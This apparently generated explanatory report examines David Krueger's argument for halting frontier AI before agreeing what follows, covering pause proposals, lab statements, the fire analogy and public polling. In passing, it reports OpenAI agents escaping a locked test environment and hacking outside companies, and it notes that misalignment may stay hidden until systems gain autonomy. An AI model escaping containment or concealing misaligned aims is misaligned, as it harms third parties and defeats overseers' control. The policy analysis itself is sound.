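# The argument for halting frontier AI before agreeing on what comes afterwards

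## What would be halted, and which questions about afterwards are left open?

The stop-first argument is the claim that governments can and should halt the development of the most capable AI systems before people agree on what follows the halt. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, made the case in 2026 by comparing the situation to a burning house, where people should put out the fire before deciding the rest. The questions left open include how long the halt would last, what test would end it and what kind of future people want from AI. Advocates of a halt also disagree about what exactly would stop.

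Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all do this work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but the companies now discuss it openly. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

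Newspapers and company leaders tend to use "pause" for three things that this report distinguishes. A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable frontier AI, whatever its length. A pause is a halt with a built-in end, either a date or a set of conditions. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it.

Some researchers think the next AI systems could be catastrophic because they worry about recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, so each generation may build the next faster than people could. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Misalignment may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy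 or capability, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes said that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, in a remark reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). A company could therefore end up relying on an AI to build ever stronger systems when nobody has been able to check that AI's aims. Krueger told Nolan that doing this without clear alignment would be "insane". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and those who put it above 90%, though this leaves out researchers who think the danger is negligible.

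### Proposals from six months to no end date

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023 and eventually signed by more than 31,000 people. It urged all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate would continue. No leading lab paused, and GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier.

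Other proposals set conditions instead of a date. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It does not directly address less capable models.

An indefinite halt begins with no set end date or conditions for lifting it, and Krueger's version leaves both to be decided later. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Carroll gave this as a reason to prepare the means for either, but did not call for a ban.

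A more detailed proposal came on 1 December 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argued that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's order of events is the same as Krueger's, but he has published plans for whether the talks succeed or fail, so his proposal does not leave the question of what comes afterwards entirely open.

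The companies themselves favour pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level arrive, either in one country or internationally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Two steps that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 give an idea of the scale. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones.

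Lifland's group has modelled how much delay such measures would produce. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in force while AI sped up its own development, would put off AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay to pre-training, with research carrying on, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Still, they suggest that a ban on big training runs alone may gain little time if research continues, and that an effective halt would also have to cover the companies' daily experiments.

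Enforcement on that scale worries people. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a DealBook panel in November. The entrepreneur Max Hodak described a ban on training, the narrower target, as "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### What changed in 2026

Calls to slow down used to come mainly from academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres. According to Axios, that changed with a series of disclosures by AI companies. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

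A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, but warn of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They write that society "may need the option to buy time". But they say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

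The request is for the means to slow down, not for any company to slow down or stop now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed without knowing whether or when slowing down would be necessary, because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

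The list of names is unusual for such a competitive industry. The statement had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its own page later showed 1,386. The signatories include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence. Most of their colleagues did not sign. Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those staff numbers presumably include many people who do no AI research, and the senior scientists signed at a much higher rate. The most obvious absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

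OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", and Altman said the company had helped shape the petition's language. Soares found the wording, such as what society "may need", too soft. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether to act yet. The signatories range from Carroll, who can imagine an indefinite ban, to an OpenAI employee known as viemccoy, who opposes stopping and promises to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever".

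The White House took a lighter approach at the end of September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

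The companies have since moved somewhat further on their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". By 6 December, Amodei was willing to back a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, but put the chances of one at "very low", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

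### Five questions about afterwards

Any halt raises five questions about what comes next. Their answers would have to come from different sources, though the questions are easy to confuse with one another.

1. How long does the halt last? The 2023 letter's signatories asked for at least six months. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is mostly technical, about how hard alignment is and how quickly research on it moves. It also has a political side, since a halt lasts only while governments keep it up, and Amodei doubts that they could do so for long.

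2. What do people do in the meantime? Here the answer is technical and administrative. Besides safety protocols, the 2023 signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Amodei says that a pause made little sense back then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones, whereas current models offer plenty to study. If so, the value of the time depends on which models exist when the halt begins.

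3. By what test does development resume? These tests are the exit conditions. The 2023 letter's standard was safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", and Lifland's is knowing "with high confidence" how to build dangerous systems safely. Turning either phrase into a measurement is a technical problem, and if Xerxes is right about the limits of current testing, nobody has solved it. How much confidence is enough is a moral question. A stricter test means a longer wait for whatever good the technology would do, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, puts a lot of weight on that.

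4. Who decides? This is a political question, and distrust of the companies runs through most of the answers. The 2023 signatories did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to set the pace, and points out that voters and officials cannot decide anything without better information about what the labs are doing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A government agency would not end the argument. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training, but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. And viemccoy fears a "bureaucratic hell" in which developers can never meet the requirements for going ahead.

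5. What future are people aiming for? This one is moral, and more research on alignment would not settle it. The 2023 signatories imagined a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has and takes time to adapt. Altman and Brockman want AI to keep getting smarter, but with people still in control. For viemccoy the goal is a galaxy that humans share with many superintelligences. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, instead of fighting to retain control. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and disputes Axios' reporting on the matter.

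## How does the argument go, and how far does the fire analogy carry it?

David Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. His work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to his official Mila biography, *David Scott Krueger*. In 2023 he initiated a statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics. He then helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, but left after about six months. He told the interviewer Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (2026) that he wanted to keep speaking in public and thought the institute's research and safety testing fell well short of what the danger required. He now campaigns through Evitable, whose name means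 "not inevitable".

Krueger set out the stop-first argument in a short blog essay in spring 2026, probably in April, when he was taking part in a writing residency called Inkhaven. Residents had to publish at least 500 words every day that month, according to the blog Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for April 2026*. Krueger has said that he was also working full-time at Evitable and tried to finish each post in an hour or two. He makes several steps of the argument only in other posts and interviews.

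### What Krueger puts off, and why

Krueger begins by supposing that campaigners have succeeded in halting AI development, and asks what happens next. He lists questions that people sometimes want answered before they will even consider stopping. Most are about what comes after a halt, but one is whether anyone can stop AI from advancing at all. He thinks people can try to stop AI without answering them. The question of whether anyone can stop AI is an odd one to include, since nobody can wait until after a halt to find out whether a halt is possible. Krueger answers that question elsewhere.

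He then asks the reader to imagine a house fire. The short version of his plan is to put out the fire and then do everything else. The longer version has five steps:

1. Put out the fire.
2. Check that it is really out and not still smouldering somewhere.
3. Assess the damage, including whatever you did to the house while fighting the fire.
4. Understand why the fire started and how to prevent another one, for example with more extinguishers or a habit of setting a timer when something is on the stove.
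5. Decide whether to turn the burner on again.

Krueger does not translate each step into AI policy, but this is easy to do. Checking for smouldering would mean looking for secret training runs. The damage would include losses from the halt as well as harm from the race, and the cause would be the pressure on companies and countries to outdo each other. The burner is AI development. Krueger asks whether to relight it at all, so he allows for a permanent halt.

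He gives two reasons for halting AI before deciding what comes next. One is that a campaign to stop AI depends on common ground, and people who see very different roles for AI in society would start arguing as soon as they discussed what should follow. The other is that everyone should get a say in that decision, and most people will need time to learn enough about AI to take part.

Krueger is more interested in spending a pause on social reform than on technical research, which most people he talks to would prefer. He wants a reckoning with how humanity came so close to eliminating itself, new processes that let the collective interest rather than competition set the pace and direction of AI, and better ways for societies to make decisions and work out what is true. He also suggests a "bill of rights" for the information age. It would include a right to talk to a person when dealing with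 a large organisation, a right to appeal important decisions to a human, protection from manipulative technology and AI impersonation, and payment for people whose data AI companies use.

These proposals illustrate Krueger's point about common ground. Many people who fear extinction would have no opinion on data payments, or would oppose them. If he had made his bill of rights a condition of stopping, he would have lost some of these people's support.

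### The premises

Put in order, with the missing steps filled in from his other work, the argument looks like this:

1. If companies keep building more capable frontier AI, there is a large chance that humanity dies out or loses control of its future. (Fact)
2. Nobody knows how close the danger is, and a halt becomes harder to arrange as time passes. (Fact)
3. Governments are able to halt frontier AI development. (Partly fact, partly politics)
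4. Avoiding extinction matters more than what a halt would cost. (Value)
5. People who want different futures can agree to stop, and would find it harder to agree if they had to choose a future first. (Politics)
6. Everyone should have a say in what follows. (Value)
7. People can answer the questions about afterwards during the halt, and will understand AI better by then. (Politics, with some fact)
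8. Leaving those questions open will not prevent the halt. (Politics)

Conclusion: governments should halt frontier AI development now, and people should settle what follows during the halt.

In the essay, Krueger argues mostly for the claims about politics and for giving everyone a say, and he presents the danger by exclaiming that the house is on fire. He told Mattila that the end of humanity is "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. As he sees it, researchers have spent more than a decade on how to align AI, test whether it is safe and understand its decisions, and still have no plan that would solve these problems in a known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. He also expects companies and countries to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. These are good reasons to worry, but getting from them to a probability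 above half takes a lot of personal judgement.

Krueger's case that governments can stop AI is more concrete. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, posted on 1 April 2026, he proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Effectively only one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips. This makes a halt look physically possible, though the post gives few details. One reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC altogether, given that he expects people to keep their phones and laptops, and the post doesn't make this clear.

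Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* that mandatory safety tests make little sense unless developers have to stop when their systems fail. A government that wants meaningful tests would therefore need the power to halt development anyway. Whether governments would halt development is a political question, and Krueger predicts in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* that once people take the danger seriously, they will prefer stopping to subtler policies.

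The claim about values has a gap in it. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, reasons that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that every halt is worth its price. Roughly, a halt is worth having if

r × L > C

where r is how much the halt lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is how bad the catastrophe would be, and C is the cost of the halt. Krueger takes L to be so large that C hardly matters. But r could be close to zero. If companies stopped for a year, learned nothing useful and then went back to racing, they would have postponed the danger without reducing it much. How large r is depends on how long the halt lasts and what people do with it, and those are among the questions that Krueger leaves for later.

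I think this explains why he wants a halt with no end date.

When a fixed-term pause ends, companies start building again unless someone has solved the problem. Under an indefinite halt, they stay stopped until people decide otherwise, so the halt can lower the risk even if nobody has planned how to use the time. The stop-first argument is therefore much weaker as a case for a six-month pause. In September, Krueger called for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*. His provisional answer to how long the halt should last is therefore until people agree to resume.

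### How much planning does a halt need?

Someone who says that a halt need not wait for a plan could mean any of three things:

- Nobody needs a plan at all.
- A plan would be useful, but people don't have to agree on one before they stop.
- People have to agree on a few points before they stop, and can leave the rest.

Krueger's essay fits the view that a plan is useful but agreement on it is unnecessary. He writes that it is "great to have a plan" but that "we shouldn't let not having one stop us". He also drafted a bill of rights, which suggests he sees value in planning. He claims only that people need not answer the questions before *trying* to stop AI. Campaigners can start work without knowing the exit conditions, even if governments later want to see some before they sign.

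Krueger would start to care about the later questions if uncertainty over them were preventing the halt. His position therefore depends on a political judgment that it isn't, which could be wrong. One reader of the essay objected that a campaign against something rallies few people unless it also offers them a better future. If that is right, or if a government refuses to halt without knowing when development may resume, then by Krueger's own reasoning somebody has to start answering the later questions.

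Krueger does want agreement on enforcement. The plan in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* requires a serious international commitment and ways for countries to check on each other. Governments would have to agree on which chips and factories to remove and who inspects them. Krueger is fairly specific about how to stop, but he leaves open what the halt is for and what would end it.

Other proposals differ in how much they settle before a halt. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a single company could stop its capability research on its own terms, then refine the definition of stopping with other companies and countries. But he would settle one exit condition at the start: the company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project specifies much more in Plan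 A, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Kokotajlo says the time is for solving alignment, sharing out the benefits of AI and keeping power from ending up in a few hands, among other things.

### Is the danger as plain as a fire?

People in front of a burning house can see the flames, so they don't have to persuade each other that it is on fire. With AI, even people who have thought hard about the danger disagree about its size. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years. An AI company sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

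Politicians and executives are also divided. The heads of leading AI labs warned in September that AI could slip beyond human control, according to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). President Trump vehemently opposed the action they called for, The Canadian Press reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some tech leaders resented the suggestion that they need outside help to keep their AI safe.

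The fire analogy is also weaker because nobody can say what an AI catastrophe would look like. When Mattila asked how powerful AI would lead to catastrophe, Krueger began by admitting that "we do not actually know". He then described a world where AI controls weapons, industry and government, and where robots design and build more robots. Mattila grants that a catastrophe is possible, but thinks the burden of proof falls on people who would restrict basic freedoms to prevent it.

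People leave a building when the alarm rings, before they see any flames. They are right to do so even if the alarm is often false, because going outside takes only a few minutes. Halting frontier AI would mean giving up far more, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence. Krueger's other analogy, a train running towards a cliff whose position nobody knows, suits the uncertainty better. The passengers have a reason to brake early, but some may doubt that there is a cliff.

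The disagreement over timing matters less than it seems. Krueger told Mattila that superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years, and superhuman robots perhaps four years later. Decker's three safe years are compatible with this. If governments need several years to negotiate a halt, they would have to start now on either view.

The fire analogy takes the danger for granted, so it is a poor way to convince someone who doubts the danger. This flaw doesn't weaken Krueger's claim about the order of events, because people who already think the danger is serious can agree to stop without first choosing a future, even if they still have many others to persuade.

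### Putting it out takes years

Firefighters can usually put out a house fire in hours, but Krueger expects a halt to take a long time to arrange, since the US government would have to decide on one, reach an agreement with China and then bring in the rest of the world. The halt might then have to last decades, because he thinks the technical problems could take that long to solve or be unsolvable for the kind of AI companies build today.

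In a burning kitchen, anyone who stops to discuss smoke alarms has stopped fighting the fire. Governments have more people, so diplomats can negotiate a halt while researchers draft the conditions for ending it. This removes one of the best reasons for not planning. Urgency is a good reason not to delay a halt until the plan is ready, but it doesn't justify putting off writing the plan. The fire analogy also doesn't support the view that no plan is needed.

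The long timescale does support Krueger's wish to give everyone a say. People might manage some of a worldwide discussion about the future of AI over several years, but they couldn't in the time it takes to put out a fire.

### A fire has no benefits

People would miss AI, unlike a house fire, and many expect much more from it than it has delivered so far. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and fears that a pause would lead to it never being developed. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares such fears to a burning person refusing help in case they can never get warm again.

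The stove in Krueger's kitchen is useful, but he can say that he only wants to turn off a burner until people understand why the fire started. In *Stop!*, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) suggests how people could keep benefiting from AI during a halt. He believes that advanced AI will save lives, but that specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can do so without general superintelligence. The benefits of existing models have also only begun to spread. If Ralston is right, a halt would give up only what more capable general systems could add.

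This reply works better for Ralston than for Krueger, who would like to remove the giant AI data centres and all the recent chips. Krueger told Mattila that people would keep their consumer electronics but that there would be "no more AI computers". Much of what today's models do would presumably be lost too. In the analogy, he would tear out the stove. Replacing the hardware could take years, since he says no single employee at TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips, only the company as a whole.

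How much the delay to better medicine weakens the argument depends on the risk of extinction and the length of the halt. If extinction is more likely than not, even a long delay is worthwhile. If the risk is 1% and the halt lasts for generations, the case for halting is far less obvious, and people would want to know the likely length before they agreed. A householder doesn't face this tradeoff, because letting a fire burn has no advantages.

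### Whose house is it?

A family can put out a fire in its own kitchen without asking anyone. The AI companies own their models, but everyone else is at risk too. This difference mostly helps Krueger's argument. Firefighters don't wait for the owner's consent when a fire could spread to the neighbours, and by the same reasoning governments need not wait for the companies' consent. But no authority comparable to a fire brigade covers both the United States and China.

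In the fire analogy, some of the loudest alarms also come from the people who own the stoves, the AI companies themselves. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* raised the question of what the companies have to gain, since they are also trying to shape the controls. Their warnings may be sincere and correct, but other people still have reason to be wary of letting them write the rules.

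After a fire, the owners can decide for themselves what to do about the burner, but it is unclear who would decide about AI after a halt. Krueger wants everyone to have a say, but whoever runs the inspections would start with a good deal of control over when development resumes. Mattila worries about governments gaining that kind of power. Krueger can reply that a few companies are now making the decision for everybody, so carrying on is not a neutral way to wait for a public debate. That is a fair defence of halting, but it doesn't make it any easier to postpone the question of who decides, because the institutions that enforce the halt could end up deciding by default.

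### A fire stays out

A family can stop watching a fire once the embers are cold, so Krueger's instruction to check for smouldering covers an hour or a night. After a halt, people would still know how to build AI, and companies and governments would still have reasons to do it. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, Krueger accepts that governments might need programmes to stop anyone from restarting the development of advanced AI hardware, and might have to watch former industry workers. He says this would not require anything approaching mass surveillance. He also warns that chips will spread and models will improve, so the longer governments wait, the more they are likely to miss.

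The fire analogy fails most seriously because putting out a fire is a single act, after which people can turn to other things, whereas governments would have to keep a halt going. They could not do that without rules, and some of those rules would settle questions that Krueger wants to leave for later. A ban on open fires during a drought is a closer match. People who live near a forest can support the ban without agreeing on whether the land should become a park or a timber plantation, but they need to know what counts as an open fire, who patrols the forest and who can lift the ban.

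## Can people who want different futures agree to stop?

The people living near the forest agree on what to do but not on why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article. Krueger hopes for something similar with AI, and in *What happens after we stop AI* describes stopping as "something that most people could get behind".

### Agreement without shared reasons

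Sunstein was writing about judges, who may have incompatible theories of what the law is for but still have to decide the case in front of them. When an abstract question divides them, they can often settle the case by turning to a more concrete one. For example, two judges can agree that the police needed a warrant to search a certain car, even if one cares about privacy and the other about following precedent.

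The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more ambitious kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. Citizens with different religions and philosophies would agree on principles of justice for their whole society, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls expected such a consensus to survive a shift in power, because each side believes in the principles. He contrasted it with a truce, which a group keeps only while it is too weak to win. Sunstein's judges need to agree only on the case. If groups likewise agree only on a halt, they could end up with something closer to a truce, and one of them might break it once it gained the upper hand.

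*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy. It argues that researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, should cooperate with researchers who worry about much more advanced systems. For example, both groups might support stricter norms for publishing AI research that criminals could misuse, even if only one group cares about the long-term risks.

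Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement when nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would say that a halt meets both conditions. But Stix and Maas admit that others might contest the assumption of urgency, and a person who rejects it has no reason to set the dispute aside.

Such agreements can also go wrong. If the parties never examine their differences, they may not know where their agreement stops, and a new question can divide them without warning. They may also rush to agree on one policy and cut short a conversation that would have led both of them to prefer another. Stix and Maas therefore treat the method as a stopgap. They think the worst case is agreement on something vague like "responsible AI development", because people then stop arguing about principles without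 having agreed on a policy.

The method is harder to apply to a halt than to a court case. Once judges have ruled, their different reasons hardly matter to the parties. But people's reasons for supporting a halt affect when they will want to end it. Someone who feared extinction may want to resume development once researchers solve alignment, while someone who wanted to save jobs may not, because AI that reliably does what employers want could replace even more workers.

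### Who might join, and what they want next

The Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) and the Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) give a fair idea of who might join a coalition for a halt. The table sorts some of their supporters by what they want. The last column is an inference from what the supporters have said or endorsed, and many people belong in more than one row.

| Aim | Examples | What they want after a halt | Would solving alignment be enough to resume? |
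|---|---|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | Many members of the public, few well-known campaigners | People remain the most capable minds on Earth | No |
| Build it once it is safe | Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Superintelligence that cannot harm people, with a stronger public say | Largely |
| Keep AI as a tool | Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader; the actor Stephen Fry | Controllable AI for medicine and other practical problems | Probably not |
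| Protect jobs | AFL-CIO Tech Institute; SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Work for people and a share of the gains | No |
| Protect faith and family | Institute for Family Studies; Congress of Christian Leaders | AI that does not take the place of family, friends or church | No |
| Protect democracy | Public Citizen, a consumer group | Voters, rather than companies, decide how AI changes society | Only if voters agreed |

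All these people could prefer a ban on superintelligence to the current race, and most would also like the AI companies to have less power. They would start to disagree once someone announced that alignment was solved. Bengio might then be ready to go ahead, but most of the others would still have their original reason for wanting a ban.

What people want afterwards also affects which halt they would choose now. People who want AI as a tool expect companies to keep improving it for medicine and science. Krueger's plan to remove the advanced chips would prevent much of that, though it might suit someone who never wants superintelligence.

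A little arithmetic helps to show when the coalition would hold. Suppose that a supporter values the future she wants at A, the future her allies want at B, and carrying on with the race at R. If q is her estimate of the chance that her side gets its way after the halt, she should support a halt when

q × A + (1 − q) × B > R

Suppose someone values the future her side wants (A) at 100, the future her allies want (B) at 40 and a continued race (R) at 50. If she thinks her side has a 70% chance of getting its future after a halt, the halt is worth 82 to her, so she joins. Her allies may have the reverse preferences and also give themselves a 70% chance, so they join too, although the two estimates can't both be right. If governments then write terms that favour her allies, the halt is worth only 40 to her and she would prefer the race. If she had valued her allies' future at 60, she would still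 support the halt.

A coalition for a halt is therefore most stable among people who would rather live in each other's futures than keep racing. Those who think extinction is more likely than not have a very low R, so they can accept almost any ally. Leaving the terms open also attracts people who join only because they expect to win, and who would leave when somebody writes the terms down.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

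The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control. A short introduction lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction, without ranking them, so readers can sign for any of these reasons.

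Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, counted more than 29,000 signatures in the first days. The count had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

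The range of signatories is more impressive than their number. They include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The former Irish president Mary Robinson also signed, as did a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, one of the Pope's advisers on AI, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

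Their reasons differ widely, as in the agreements Sunstein describes. Hardin (2026) collected comments from several of them in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Bengio describes the scientific work needed "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he is thinking about how to get there. Fry sees "simply no need" for it. Moore considers it immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about companies that groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", a problem people already have with much weaker systems.

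The signatories also agree less about what they are asking for than the word "prohibition" suggests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone who wants superintelligence never to exist could sign the same sentence and mean a ban. In Sunstein's case the judges agree on the ruling, whereas the signatories' agreement is closer to the vague kind that Stix and Maas warn about.

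Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has defended the loose wording. He thinks experts should work out legal definitions after the political will for a ban exists. He argues that legislators did the same with child pornography, agreeing that they needed a ban before they settled who counts as a child and which images to forbid. This is a reasonable precedent for how laws get written, but those legislators could already point to plenty of images that nobody wanted to allow. With no example of superintelligence yet, governments would have to draw the line among weaker systems, and companies and researchers disagree about where it should go.

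Even this short text contained terms that put people off. An OpenAI employee refused to sign partly because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of working on it. Dean Ball objected that a prohibition could end in centralised development. Someone who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction would happily have signed a demand for scientific consensus alone, but did not want such a decision to depend on polls or a vote. These are only a few people, but the last case fits Krueger's prediction that adding a condition about what happens next will drive away people who agree on stopping.

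### What the 64% agreed to

The institute published a poll along with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

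The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents oppose developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% chose the first view and 34% the second.

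The split between "never" and "once it is safe" is the best evidence in the polling for the stop-first argument. Neither answer had majority support, so a campaign that insisted on one of them would start with support from about a third of the public. A campaign that left the matter open could appeal to nearly two-thirds. However, the pollsters got that combined figure by adding the two answers together, and they didn't ask whether the two groups would work together. It is somewhat reassuring that 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, in a separate question where no adding was needed.

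The institute describes the 5% figure as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but these respondents said that superhuman AI should be developed "as quickly as possible". About another 11% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. Tegmark counts that 11%, along with people who weren't sure, as opponents of racing when he claims that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

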